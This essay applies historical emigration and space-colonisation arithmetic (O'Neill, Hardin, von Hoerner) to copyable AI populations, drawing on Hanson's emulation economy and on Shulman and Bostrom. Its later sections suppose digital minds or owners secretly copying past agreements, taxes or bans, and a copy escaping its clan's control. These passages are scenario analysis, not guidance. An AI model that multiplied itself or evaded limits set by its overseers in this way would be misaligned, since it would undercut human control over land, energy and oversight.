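Steamships made the Atlantic crossing cheaper but did little to lower the price of a farm. The main saving came from the shorter voyage, because emigrants earned nothing at sea. Immigration to the United States rose from about 140,000 in the 1820s to over 5 million in the 1880s. Steam wasn't the only cause, since most people who fled the Irish Famine went by sail. But it made the journey practical for people who weren't desperate, and many who couldn't afford a farm found work in American factories instead.

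Cheaper travel also made it easier to go home. Malthus's labourer expected never to see his family again, but by the early twentieth century roughly a third of European immigrants to the United States went back. Counting only departures therefore overstates how much emigration reduced the population at home.

The same ships carried goods. Madison estimated in his National Gazette article that American trade supported about 800,000 people in Britain, though he admitted that part of the calculation was very vague. From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought so much American grain to Europe that bread became cheaper and many landowners had to accept lower rents. This relieved pressure on European land without anyone leaving. On the American frontier, cheaper access increased the pressure. When railways reached new counties in the 1850s, land prices there rose slightly relative to farm wages.

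The more people leave each year, the sooner the frontier fills up. Madison estimated that Britain and Ireland, with about ten million people, could send out 500,000 a year without shrinking. Suppose the frontier has room for ten million people and, for now, that nobody has children there. If the crossing is so expensive that only 50,000 people can go each year, the frontier stays open for 200 years, but nine-tenths of those who might have left have to stay. If the crossing is cheap enough for all 500,000 to go, Britain and Ireland get ten times as much relief each year, but only for 20 years.

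Both crossings take ten million people in the end, so which is better for the people at home depends on what happens in the meantime. If families become smaller after fifty years, the cheap crossing leaves no outlet for the thirty years before that, while the expensive one helps a few people throughout. Birth rates were already falling in much of Europe when the United States restricted immigration by law in 1921 and 1924. Its residents decided to close the country while it was still far from full.

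### When one arrival is enough

Settlers have children, which can matter more than the fare. The table shows how long the same frontier takes to fill at different rates of growth. The last column starts with a single arrival, which wouldn't work for people but could for software.

| Growth of the population already on the frontier | 50,000 arrivals a year | 500,000 arrivals a year | One arrival in total |
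|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 years | 20 years | Never |
| Doubles every 25 years | 68 years | 16 years | 581 years |
| Doubles every year | 7 years | 4 years | 23 years |

An expensive crossing keeps a frontier open only if the people who get there multiply slowly. If settlers had no children, ten times as many arrivals would fill the frontier ten times as fast. At the growth rate Malthus gave for America, they would fill it about four times as fast, and if the population doubled every year, less than twice as fast.

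Doubling every year is an illustration, not a forecast for AI. As long as every machine has to come from Earth, high launch costs would keep the frontier open for a long time, as in the first row. The last column is possible only if factories on the frontier can build the machines. With one doubling a year, the frontier would then have ten million instances after 23 years, and the number on Earth would have fallen by at most one.

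## Sending people into space: the calculations of 1959 and 1975

In *The Colonization of Space* (1974), the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed colonies in space, each a pair of hollow cylinders about four miles across and 16 miles long, with parks, rivers and homes on the inside walls. The cylinders would spin to imitate gravity. Sunlight would power them, and most of their material would come from the Moon and later from the asteroids. Once the first few colonies existed, the workforce of each could build another in six years.

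O'Neill hoped this would make Earth less crowded without anyone forcing people to have fewer children. In an interview with the writer Stewart Brand, excerpted on the website Afflictor, he called space communities "perhaps the only realistic non-violent way" for Earth's population to fall.

O'Neill tested the idea on what he considered the worst case, in which the population keeps growing at 1.98% a year both on Earth and in the colonies. Earth would have 16.5 billion people by about 2050. Emigration would then take less than 30 years to reduce that number to 1.2 billion, which he suggested as a possible optimum. The asteroids contain enough material to house 20,000 times the population of 1974, so at this growth rate the material would last about 500 years.

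In this scenario, people leave faster than births replace them, as they did in Ireland, but at a much higher rate. About 1.3% of Ireland's people left each year. O'Neill's plan would need an average of almost 11% of the people still on Earth to leave each year for 30 years. About 900,000 people would have to leave each day just to stop a population of 16.5 billion from growing.

The plan works in theory because colonies double every six years while the human population doubles only every 35, so there is soon more room in space than people need. An AI population could fill a new machine as soon as someone switched it on, so adding machines would not create the same surplus of room.

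O'Neill also thought the colonies could help people who never left Earth. In *Space Colonization and Energy Supply to Earth* (1975), his testimony to a committee of Congress, he proposed that colonists build solar power stations and send the electricity down by microwave. He expected most heavy industry to move into space eventually. Like the American grain that lowered rents in Europe, this would relieve pressure at home through trade, without requiring mass emigration.

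He thought the first colony, with 10,000 people, could exist as early as 1988 and one for up to 20 million by 2008, but nobody has built either.

### Three million dollars a person

The Danish clergyman Otto Diederich Lutken suggested other planets as an outlet for surplus population in 1758, forty years before Malthus's essay, according to The Space Review's *Planetary demographics and space colonization*. Two centuries later, the biologist Garrett Hardin found that almost any lay audience would raise the idea when he spoke about population. In 1958 the Associated Press reported that Monsignor Irving DeBlanc, who ran the family-life office of a national Catholic organisation, favoured the idea. DeBlanc regretted how often people called birth control the only answer.

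Hardin replied with a short paper, which appeared in Portuguese as *A migração interestelar e o problema da população* (1959). He assumed that the emigrants would have to go to another star, since no other planet orbiting the Sun looked habitable. The nearest, Alpha Centauri, is 4.3 light years away, and the rockets then planned for trips to the Moon would have taken 129,000 years to reach it. Hardin deliberately used a very optimistic estimate of 350 years for a future nuclear ship.

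He then estimated the cost per passenger. He thought a rocket ship could hardly cost less than $50 a pound, even with mass production and without counting research. Nobody knew how much a ship for such a voyage would weigh, so he used the figures for a nuclear submarine, the Seawolf, which weighed 3,000 tons and carried 100 men. That is 60,000 pounds of ship per man, which would cost $3 million at $50 a pound.

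The population of the United States was growing by 3 million a year. Sending that many people away would cost $9 trillion a year, twenty times the national product of about $450 billion. Hardin wrote that many philanthropic citizens thought America had a duty to solve the world's population problem. The world was adding 123,000 people a day, and he calculated that removing one day's growth would cost Americans 82% of their income for a year.

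O'Neill's first colony would have cost almost exactly as much per person. He estimated $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars for 10,000 people, or about $3.1 million each. His second colony would cost $34.1 billion but hold at least 100,000 people, or at most about $340,000 each. Later colonies would make nearly everything themselves, so emigrants would pay mainly for transport. O'Neill thought one or two years' salary might eventually cover the move for a family of three.

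Hardin didn't believe these estimates. In a set of replies to O'Neill by Eckholm, Hardin and colleagues, he cited a rule of thumb that new enterprises cost between two and twenty times the most careful official estimate, and more if the technology is exotic. He has been right so far about how hard it is to start. Still, his $3 million is the price of a ship built on Earth and used once, so it is little help in estimating costs on a frontier with its own factories.

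Even O'Neill told Brand that a trip between a colony and Earth would probably cost about as much, relative to income, as an Atlantic crossing in the 1700s. At such fares, only about 80,000 settlers had reached English North America by 1751, by Franklin's count. That is hard to reconcile with 11% of humanity leaving Earth every year.

### Who leaves and who stays

Hardin complained in the same reply that people often quoted his $3 million figure but, as far as he knew, never mentioned the argument he considered decisive. That argument starts from the ship's fixed supplies, which mean that passengers on a 350-year voyage could have children only to replace those who died. Ten generations would have to keep to this rule, along with strict control of marriage and much else, without changing their minds about the purpose of the trip.

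Yet people proposed migration to the stars to avoid limiting births, and the people they sent would have to limit theirs on the ships. If Earth sent away all its population growth, which was then 1.7% a year, the ships would hold six times Earth's population by the time the first one arrived.

Hardin based his selection argument on this. Only people willing to limit births would be suitable passengers, so they would leave and the unwilling would stay. The next generation on Earth would come from parents who did not limit their families, which would make the population problem worse. Eventually nobody left on Earth would be fit to board the ships. Hardin thought the argument held whether children got their attitude to family size from their parents' genes or from their upbringing.

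Hardin's argument is weaker for people than he believed. It applies to sealed ships but not to O'Neill's colonies, where parents could have as many children as they liked while there was room. Blanc and Wacziarg found that Europe's emigrants came disproportionately from large families, the people Hardin expected to stay. Attitudes to family size also turned out to be easy to change. In Brazil, for example, a largely Catholic country, the birth rate has fallen below two children per woman.

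For software the argument is stronger, because a copy has exactly the same weights as the original. The argument also applies to companies. Suppose half of the companies that run AI systems agree to put all their new machines in orbit, and the other half don't. The second group can then use the land and electricity that the first gives up, and its systems make up a growing share of the AI on Earth. Any voluntary departure has this weakness, because it leaves Earth to the systems and companies least willing to go.

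### Outgrowing the speed of light

Hardin's objections concern money, ships and passengers, and better technology might remove some of them. In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975), the radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner asked what would happen if technology were perfect. He began with the emigration analogy. When Europe got too crowded, people left for America and Australia, which "solved the problem for a while", so it seems natural to do the same with other planets.

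Von Hoerner imagined a civilisation that can travel at almost the speed of light and settles every habitable planet it reaches. Its territory is a sphere around the home planet, with radius R and volume V = (4/3)πR³. If the edge moves outwards at the speed of light, c, the volume increases by 4πR²c a year. Dividing this by V gives the yearly rate at which the territory grows:

growth rate of the territory = 3c/R

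The rate falls as the sphere gets larger, because the edge can't speed up. A population that grows by 2% a year needs 2% more planets each year to avoid more crowding. The sphere can provide them until 3c/R drops to 0.02, at a radius of 150 light years. Von Hoerner credited the idea of this limit to another astronomer, Frank Drake.

He estimated that a sphere of this size contains 500,000 stars and 30,000 habitable planets. A population growing at 2% a year multiplies 30,000-fold in about 500 years. After that its growth would have to slow, however good its ships were.

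The star count seems to be a mistake. At von Hoerner's density of stars, the sphere would hold about 30,000 stars and fewer than 2,000 habitable planets, and the population would fill them in about 370 years. The correction hardly affects his conclusion, because dividing the number of planets by sixteen removes only four doublings of the population.

The calculation is also too optimistic about crowding at the centre. It assumes that the population is spread evenly over all the planets, so Earth gets no more crowded until every other planet is as full as Earth. But new planets become available only at the edge. Those near Earth would fill first, and emigrants from Earth would then have to travel past them for up to 150 years. A population growing at 2% a year becomes about twenty times as large in that time. Earth could therefore become much more crowded long before the frontier was full.

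Beyond 150 light years, the frontier can still support slower growth, such as 1% a year out to 300 light years or 0.1% out to 3,000. A population whose growth slowed to match could keep expanding for a very long time without becoming more crowded. In a passage from *Engines of Creation* that accompanies a post by David Coutts, the engineer Eric Drexler explained that the room available to a steadily expanding civilisation grows with the cube of time, which exponential growth always overtakes. He expected this to happen within one or two thousand years at most.

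Von Hoerner also considered staying near the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson had suggested that an advanced civilisation might take Jupiter apart and use the material to build a shell around the Sun, slightly larger than Earth's orbit. The shell would have about 560 million times the area of Earth, but people would fill it in 1,000 years if the population grew by 2% a year. The Sun produces about 60 trillion times the power humanity used in 1972, but energy use was growing at 7% a year in the West. At that rate, people would need the Sun's entire output within 450 years, before they had filled the shell.

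### The same limits with a doubling every year

The last column of the table applies O'Neill's and von Hoerner's figures to a population that doubles every year, a case neither of them considered. Like the yearly doubling in the previous section, it is an illustration and not a forecast for AI.

| Resource | Size | Time to use it up at the original growth rate | Time if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
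| Asteroids, as building material | Enough for 20,000 times the population of 1974 | 500 years at 1.98% | 14 years |
| Shell around the Sun, as living space | 560 million times Earth's area | 1,000 years at 2% | 29 years |
| Shell around the Sun, as a source of power | 60 trillion times the power used in 1972 | 450 years at 7% | 46 years |

A 560-million-fold increase in area allows a population to double 29 times, however fast it grows. That takes about 1,000 years if the population doubles every 35 years, and 29 years if it doubles every year.

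The light-speed limit shrinks even more. Doubling every year corresponds to a continuous growth rate of about 69% a year, and 3c/R falls to this level at a radius of only 4.3 light years, about the distance to Alpha Centauri. By the time its first ship reached the nearest star, such a population would be twenty times as large as when the ship left, and it would start to outgrow the fastest possible expansion. Other stars are therefore almost useless as an outlet for a population that multiplies this fast, and it is effectively confined to the Solar System.

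Erik Eckholm, an environmental researcher who also replied to O'Neill, wrote that anyone who knew the arithmetic of exponential growth would see that emigration into space was irrelevant to Earth's problems. I think that is too harsh in the human case. Five hundred years is about as long as Europeans have been settling the Americas, and it is long enough for families to become smaller. If O'Neill's colonies had been feasible, they could have given Earth lasting relief. A delay of 14 or 29 years is much less valuable, because it could pass before governments agree on what to do next.

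### Energy use at 3% and 15% a year

A more recent version of these calculations uses growth rates between the two extremes. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), Robert Nachtrieb of the MIT Sloan School and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin compare energy demand growing at 3% a year, roughly the recent rate for electricity, with demand growing at 15%, which they attribute to AI. They conclude that collecting solar power in space is the obvious next step if growth continues. Blue Origin could benefit from that conclusion, but the formulas are simple enough for anyone to check.

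In their model, demand reaches a limit after a time k/r, where r is the growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the factor by which demand can grow before reaching that limit. Because k is a logarithm, even a vast increase in resources raises it only modestly. It is about 10 if the limit is the human energy use whose waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, and about 30 if the limit is the Sun's entire output.

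| Limit | At 3% a year | At 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100°C | 333 years | 67 years |
| Demand equals the whole output of the Sun | 1,000 years | 200 years |

For growth beyond the Sun, they use the same light-speed relation as von Hoerner. It gives a radius of 100 light years at 3% growth and 20 light years at 15%.

A limit of 100°C is far too lenient, because people would die long before it was reached. Von Hoerner thought Earth could tolerate only about one degree of warming from waste heat. Starting from the energy use that Nachtrieb and Smith assume, his limit would be reached in about 155 years at 3% annual growth and 31 years at 15%.

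The 15% figure should be treated with more caution than the formulas. It comes from the recent growth of data centres, which used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but the table applies it to all the world's energy use from the first year. If only data centres' use grew at 15%, waste heat would reach the boiling point about 40 years later. Nachtrieb and Smith also ran a simulation in which AI's demand grows at 15% and the rest at 2%. In that simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100.

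They don't claim that growth must continue at this pace. Expensive electricity could make AI less profitable, and more efficient chips could reduce the energy each task needs. They also mention the shift from training models to running them, which takes less energy per task, and the possibility that developers will run out of good human-written text by about 2032. They leave all of these factors out of the model and fix its growth rates in advance, so its dates show what 15% growth would lead to, but not how likely that growth is to last.

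Heat is one problem that a frontier could help with, because energy used in space doesn't warm the Earth, but how much it helps depends on how fast energy use grows. Suppose half of all energy use moved into space and demand in both places kept growing at the same rate. Earth would then reach any heat limit one doubling time later, which is 23 years at 3% annual growth but less than five years at 15%. Moving 90% of energy use off Earth would delay the limit by 77 years at 3% growth, or 15 years at 15%.

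Moving a factory into space keeps its heat off Earth, provided nobody builds another in its place. O'Neill's power stations would spare Earth the mines and smoke of ordinary power plants, but the electricity they sent down would still end up as heat on the ground, in addition to the sunlight Earth already receives.

### The growth that stopped

All of these calculations assume that growth continues, but human population growth has slowed a great deal. Von Hoerner repeated a forecast from 1960 that now looks especially bad. Over the previous 2,000 years, the growth rate of the world's population had risen in proportion to the population. Extending that curve gives an infinite number of people in 2026, on Friday 13 November according to the original forecast. Von Hoerner didn't take the infinity literally. He expected a drastic change within a few decades, which people would either bring about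 with great effort or suffer.

World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the late 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, mostly because people had smaller families. There are about 8.3 billion people today. If growth had continued at O'Neill's rate of 1.98%, there would be nearly 11 billion.

The Space Review uses this to argue that overpopulation will never drive people into space. It lists countries with fewer than the 2.1 births per woman that keep a population stable, including China at 1.77 and Iran at 1.7. India's rate was still 2.8 but falling. These numbers are more than a decade old, and the rates in China and India have fallen further since. The article also predicts that world population will peak around the middle of this century, but the United Nations now expects the peak in the 2080s.

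Its more interesting argument is that a poor and overcrowded world would have a reason to send people into space but couldn't afford to, while a world rich enough to build colonies would probably be comfortable and ageing, with few people who wanted to go. Malthus had noticed that Europe's poor likewise had reason to emigrate but couldn't afford it. If the argument is right, large-scale emigration from Earth is unlikely even if O'Neill's engineering was sound.

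Falling birth rates also count against Hardin. He thought the alternative to emigration was for governments to set and enforce limits on family size, and he admitted that nobody had any idea how. China did impose such limits, but in most countries couples chose to have fewer children without them. O'Neill allowed for this possibility. He hoped population growth would slow long before the asteroids ran out, and pointed out that any slowdown would make it easier for emigration to reduce Earth's population.

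The forecasts are wrong because births have fallen, but the formulas still apply to anything that keeps growing at a constant rate. The Space Review ends by suggesting that robots may explore the universe while most humans stay at home. Its argument about money would not apply to robots, because a richer society tends to have fewer children but can afford to build more machines. The wealth that makes people less inclined to leave Earth could pay for AI systems both in space and on the ground.

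## Robin Hanson's emulation economy: a population that grows by copying

An emulation is a hypothetical software copy of a particular human mind. To make one, engineers would scan a brain, model how its cells affect one another, and run the model on a computer. If the model were good enough, it would behave like that person and could do the same work. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, argued that emulations would multiply until they were poor, much as Malthus had expected of people. He developed the scenario in *The Age of Em* (2016), which applies ordinary economics to a world where emulations do most of the work.

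Hanson expected emulations to arrive well before any other kind of AI could replace human workers. So far the order looks more like the reverse, since AI systems already write software and nobody has emulated a human brain. But his argument about population depends on workers being software and very little on where that software came from.

### Copying until it stops paying

Hanson's main example is an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more minds like hers exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start with her skills but none of these. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends mainly on whether it could earn enough for some minimum standard of living. The copy doesn't need savings, because it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

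The same offer still makes sense after the first copy and after the hundredth. Each new lawyer competes with the others, so pay falls until another copy would no longer earn the minimum. Most lawyers might refuse to copy themselves, but Hanson points out that this makes little difference if a few agree, because their copies can fill every vacancy. Pay then settles near the lowest wage that any capable lawyer will accept, and a large share of lawyers are copies of the one who accepts it.

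In a made-up example, the first emulated lawyer can earn $100,000 a year, running a copy costs $10,000 a year, and every thousand extra lawyers lower the pay by $1,000. Copying remains profitable until there are 90,000 lawyers, each earning just enough to cover its running cost. Reaching that number from one lawyer takes between sixteen and seventeen doublings.

In the book, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once emulations of 1,000 different people were competing for jobs. He expects the economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce machines, whereas raising a human worker takes about twenty years.

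Human workers would face the same falling wages. In Hanson's earlier growth model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first raise human wages by making people more productive at the jobs they keep. Later, computers take over most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any work people can. In its account, better technology could keep wages up for a time, but land and energy would likely become the limits in the long run, because investment can't produce more of them.

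Owners of land and energy would gain from this, as Irish landowners would have gained if nobody had emigrated. Hanson expects humans to become much richer in total, even as their share of wealth falls, because they would own part of a fast-growing economy. People who owned nothing but their labor would not gain this way.

Emulations might need little room. In 1994 Hanson described one with a body seven millimetres tall that would use about 16 watts and think roughly 260 times as fast as a person. He thought billions of them could live in one high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling. A billion would need 16 gigawatts, about the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors. All the electricity the world now generates could run roughly 200 billion, leaving none for people. A population that started with one emulation would reach that number in fewer than 38 doublings.

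### Sending a mind and keeping it

If a computer can read out the complete state of an emulated mind, that state can be sent over an ordinary communication line to another computer, which continues running the mind from the same point. As Hanson describes it, this leaves the original where it was, so unlike an emigrant, the emulation leaves its first location only if someone then erases or switches off the original.

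An employer would rarely have a reason to take that step. If a mine on the Moon needs an engineer and an emulated engineer on Earth earns more than she costs to run, her employer can send a copy and keep the original working on Earth. Hanson's emulations might also hesitate to travel by signal because thieves could intercept it. He imagined that pirates who stole one copy of a mind might force millions of copies of it to work as slaves.

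Sending copies away would not raise wages at home either. Copying engineers to fill new jobs on the Moon would increase their total number without making them scarcer on Earth.

Hanson expects emulations to show little interest in space, and he concludes that slow physical transport would "hugely" discourage travel there. At 1,000 times human speed, which he considers typical, a signal to the Moon and back would seem to take 43 minutes, and a seven-month flight to Mars would seem to last almost 600 years. An emulation sent as a signal wouldn't experience the journey, but it would be cut off from its colleagues on arrival. Hanson calculates that emulations running at this speed need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, so they crowd into a few dense, hot cities.

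Fast growth is another reason to stay. If the economy on Earth doubled every month, it would grow 128-fold during a seven-month trip to Mars, and investing the cost of the ship in factories at home would have brought a very large return. The speed argument applies less to emulations that run slowly, and Hanson thinks this era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. His account explains why a frontier might not attract emulations at first, but it includes little about what would happen once growth on Earth slowed.

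The machines that make it possible to settle space could also fill up Earth. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one participant considered using factories in space that can build more factories to surround the Sun with solar collectors. Anyone with that technology could presumably build such factories on Earth too. Rivals would hurry to do so, because a faction that waited a year would fall as far behind as a country that chose not to grow for a century.

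### Behind the frontier

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) imagines a much more distant frontier, with our descendants spreading between the stars a million years from now. They send out seeds, each carrying the equipment and information to start a colony. A colony uses local materials to grow, then launches seeds of its own. Most seeds fail, and the colonists at the edge of the settled region are always the ones who spread fastest, because slower ones have fallen behind.

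If every colonist cared only about reaching the edge, the places behind it would be empty, but nobody would want to inherit them. The best resources would be gone, and only abandoned colonies and failed seeds would be left. Hanson compares the result to a forest after a wildfire. This is the only version of his frontier in which departure empties the places people started from.

Hanson thinks it more likely that a few colonists would sometimes stay. If some stayed at every settled place, they would soon build it up again. If they stayed at only a few places, their seeds would resettle the rest, though this would take a little longer. The number who stay hardly matters, because a small group can refill a place by growing.

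Hanson gave this set of assumptions at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants. He applied it to the outer region of settlement, not to the centre, where Earth is. Still, the point about those who stay holds, even without starships, for any population that can regrow from a few members, including software, which can regrow from a single copy.

### How full Earth would stay

The logistic equation, a standard model of a population with limited room, shows how much departures could reduce the number of instances at home. Hanson doesn't make this calculation, and the growth rates below are illustrations, not forecasts. N is the home population, K is the capacity, r is the growth rate and m is the departure rate.

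growth at home each year = rN(1 − N/K)

departures each year = mN

The term in brackets is the share of capacity still free. Growth is fastest relative to the population when home is nearly empty, and it stops when home is full. The population holds steady when growth exactly replaces those who leave:

rN(1 − N/K) = mN

Dividing both sides by rN gives 1 − N/K = m/r. The steady home population, N*, is therefore

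N* = K(1 − m/r)

Departures keep a share m/r of home empty. If m is as large as r or larger, home eventually empties completely.

| Growth without limits | r per year | How full home stays if 0.5% leave each year | Departure rate needed to keep home half empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.01 | 50% | 0.5% a year |
| Doubles every 25 years | 0.028 | 82% | 1.4% a year |
| Doubles every year | 0.69 | 99.3% | 35% a year |
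| Doubles every month | 8.3 | 99.9% | 35% a month |

Emigration that would leave a slowly growing country half empty has almost no effect on a population that doubles every year. Even if such a population emigrated at the Irish rate of 1.3% a year, its home would stay 98% full.

If operators only send copies, m is zero and the home population stays at K. To halve a home population that can double every year, they would have to delete originals at a rate of about 0.35 a year. If there were room at home for a million instances, 500,000 would be running there, and each year about 173,000 would leave and the same number of new ones would start.

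A single mass departure would give only brief relief. If half of a home population at capacity left at once and nobody followed, a population growing at 1% a year would take about 220 years to return to 90% of capacity. One that doubled every year would take just over three years, and one that doubled every month would take about three months.

Even these figures are probably too favourable to emigration, because the formula treats refilling as ordinary growth. For software, r is mostly the rate at which factories can build new machines. But a vacant machine can run another instance almost at once, so the slower refilling in the table applies only if each departing instance takes its machine with it.

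The model also slows growth gradually as home fills. In Hanson's economy, copying could continue at full speed as long as each copy earned more than it cost, so home would end up fuller than the formula predicts. The model also keeps K, home's carrying capacity, fixed, although more efficient chips or electricity from space would raise it. So trade with the frontier could increase the number of instances on Earth, as Franklin thought the colonies increased the number of people in Britain.

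Another simplification makes emigration look less effective than it sometimes is. In the equation, growth picks up whenever there is free room, but in Ireland after the Famine fewer people married. If emulations also chose not to fill the free room, departures could have a lasting effect, and the population might even stop growing before Earth was full.

### Smaller families and fewer copies

In his Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan calls Malthus's theory "a colossal failure for centuries" as an account of human beings, but he thinks it fits minds that people can copy like software. In a passage Caplan quotes, Hanson says the theory requires that enough emulations be willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other.

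Human birth rates fell without any such organisation. Couples in Manchester or São Paulo wanted fewer children and could have fewer whatever their neighbours did. They wanted fewer partly because a child takes years of care and schooling, and parents' time becomes more valuable as wages rise. A copy of a trained adult needs no care or schooling and can cover its own costs at once, so the higher wages that discourage births in many human families make another copy profitable.

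Hanson didn't expect small human families to last indefinitely either. If children tend to inherit their parents' wish for many children, large families gradually make up a larger share of the population. His example is the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century.

The process is slow in humans, though. Suppose one person in a million belonged to such a group and everyone else only replaced themselves. If all the group's children survived and stayed, the group would need about nine generations, or 250 years, to match the rest in number. A lot can change in that time, and Hutterite families have become much smaller since the 1950s. If one emulation in a million copied itself every year, as did each of its copies, and the others didn't, this lineage would match the rest in twenty years, or in twenty months if it doubled monthly.

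Copies also inherit their attitudes far more reliably than children do, so Hardin's claim that selection works against restraint is stronger for software. Hanson adds that lenders would speed up this selection by looking for capable minds willing to work hard for little pay. He expects the most successful minds to copy themselves whenever it was profitable and to spend nothing on luxuries that didn't make them more productive. Those that copied themselves most recklessly would run out of money.

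*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, reaches a similar conclusion for conscious software of any kind. Bostrom had already discussed the Malthusian consequences of copying in *Superintelligence* (2014). Shulman and Bostrom argue that population changes which take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. The number of digital minds might grow exponentially, or faster, until other constraints limited it. If wages fell to the cost of running another mind, they might be too low to keep a human alive.

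Deaths would free up little room, because an operator who deletes an outdated mind can immediately start the newest version on the same hardware. A human baby takes nine months to arrive and years more to become able to work. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect that economic pressure could lead to very frequent deletion without reducing the population.

Shulman and Bostrom also show how copying could defeat attempts to share the gains. Suppose a government divides $20 billion a year equally among a million people and a million digital minds, so each gets $10,000. If the minds double every year and the fund stays the same, each share is worth about $20 after ten years. The government could pay humans more, but Shulman and Bostrom think that would be hard to justify if the minds had equal moral status and greater need. To keep equal shares from shrinking, it would have to limit copying. They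 suspect people would accept limits on human reproduction if humans could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

### Owners who hold back

In the example above, a company that owned the only emulated lawyer would earn most by running 45,000 copies of her at a wage of $55,000, for a profit of $45,000 on each. If it ran 90,000, each copy would earn only what it costs to run, and the company would make nothing. Hanson expected owners to limit copies in something like this way, because they would need to recover the cost of training. He suggested that some families of copies might decide centrally how many members to have.

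This kind of restraint could be more effective than emigration. A single owner halves the number of lawyers. In a population that doubles yearly, emigration would need a departure rate of 35% a year to do the same. But the restraint weakens quickly when others own equally good lawyers. The table uses a textbook model of competition in which each owner runs the most profitable number of copies, given how many the others are running.

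| Independent owners | Total copies | Share of the 90,000 that could cover their costs | Wage | Profit on each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,000 | 50% | $55,000 | $45,000 |
| 2 | 60,000 | 67% | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| 10 | 82,000 | 91% | $18,000 | $8,000 |
| 100 | 89,000 | 99% | $11,000 | $1,000 |

With ten owners, most of the restraint on copying is gone, because each owner ignores the losses that its extra copies cause the other nine. This happens even though none of them has behaved badly or broken a promise.

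Theft could end a monopoly even sooner. A thief who ran stolen copies would take some of the market without having paid for the training. Owners would therefore have to guard every copy, including any sent to computers off Earth.

Owners in this example limit copying to keep wages high in one profession, and they have no reason to leave the electricity this frees unused. The owner of an emulated accountant or engineer can use it. Owners' restraint would reduce the pressure on land and power only if the same few owners controlled most kinds of work.

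### Minds that don't want copies

Some emulations might dislike having a copy, which would compete for the same jobs, remember the same spouse and perhaps resent having to start again without that spouse. Hanson accepts that many people would feel this way, and that few people now would choose to work for bare subsistence. He also sees practical reasons to limit the copies of any one mind. A large group of identical workers might be short of new ideas, and minds might become less able to learn after a few hundred years of experience.

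If minds differ in their attitudes to being copied, though, those who refuse leave the work to those who accept. A mind that refuses avoids having copies it doesn't want, but other minds' copies can still use up the electricity. Even a milder preference against copying would put a group at a disadvantage. Suppose a fifth of all instances shut down each year, and one group replaces its members half as fast as another that has already nearly filled Earth. In the logistic model, the slower group then shrinks by 10% a year and halves about every seven years.

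The reply is stronger if almost every mind shares the same reluctance. Exact copying would then preserve restraint just as it preserves ambition, and selection would have no differences to act on. Hanson allows for a case in which his interstellar colonists all have nearly the same personality and work to prevent deviation among their neighbours and descendants. Such colonists would expand slowly if they all wanted to.

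Shulman and Bostrom propose a deliberate version of this. Developers could create digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold an arrangement protecting humans, and those minds would design their successors to want the same. Of the possibilities, this is closest to a fall in fertility, because the restraint would come from what the minds themselves want. Shulman and Bostrom worry that it may be wrong to shape minds so precisely that they consent to their place, especially since many people would object to doing the same to children.

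The reluctance to copy would also have to be nearly universal. Human birth rates could fall even though some couples went on having ten children, but a single developer who built minds without this reluctance could take them from one in a million to a majority of all minds within twenty doublings. The reluctant minds could prevent this only if they noticed in time and had the power to stop the developer.

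### Agreements to stop copying

Without shared preferences or a single owner, holding numbers down would require an agreement, and each owner would have an incentive to break it. In the lawyer example, suppose ten owners agree to run 4,500 copies each, which keeps the total at the monopolist's 45,000. Each makes about $200 million a year. An owner who secretly increased its number to 24,750 would make about $610 million, even after the extra copies had lowered wages.

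The incentive to break an agreement to limit copying is greatest when the agreement works best, because the others' restraint keeps wages high. A couple who have a fifth child, by contrast, gain very little from their neighbours having stopped at two. Birth rates fell without couples facing this kind of temptation, so the decline is poor evidence that an agreement about copying would last.

Punishing a whole group of copies could discourage illegal copying. Hanson imagines that all copies of one person would form a "clan", which could be legally liable for its members. In his earlier article, he suggested that lenders might refuse credit to every copy of a mind if one had deliberately defaulted. If all members of a clan suffered when one copied itself illegally, the clan would have good reason to watch them closely. But if one member escaped the clan's control, that member's copies could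 form a new clan and take the old clan's jobs by accepting lower pay.

Hanson doubts that bans would work. In 1994 he expected that, without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would develop emulations anyway, and that people might copy them secretly even if every government objected. He preferred taxing copies and giving the money to those who lost out. In the lawyer example, a yearly tax of $45,000 on each copy would limit the number of copies as much as a monopoly would, but an owner who evaded the tax would keep the $45,000. In the book he concedes that strong global coordination could keep copying from driving wages down, though the surveillance required would be "hard to manage".

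Hanson may be too pessimistic about limiting the kind of copying that would crowd Earth. A few thousand copies could be very hard to find, but a billion of his emulations would use 16 gigawatts and release it all as heat. Inspectors could look for power stations and cooling systems without reading anyone's files. Even if an agreement failed to stop every illegal copy, it might still give humans the relief they need by keeping most land and electricity available to them.

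If an agreement to limit copying later collapsed, there could be less time to respond than if it had never been made. Hanson argued that computers would keep improving during any delay to emulation, so the eventual change would be more sudden. The same applies to a limit on copying. If the cost of running a mind halved every two years, a dollar could run 32 times as many minds at the end of a ten-year agreement as at the start.

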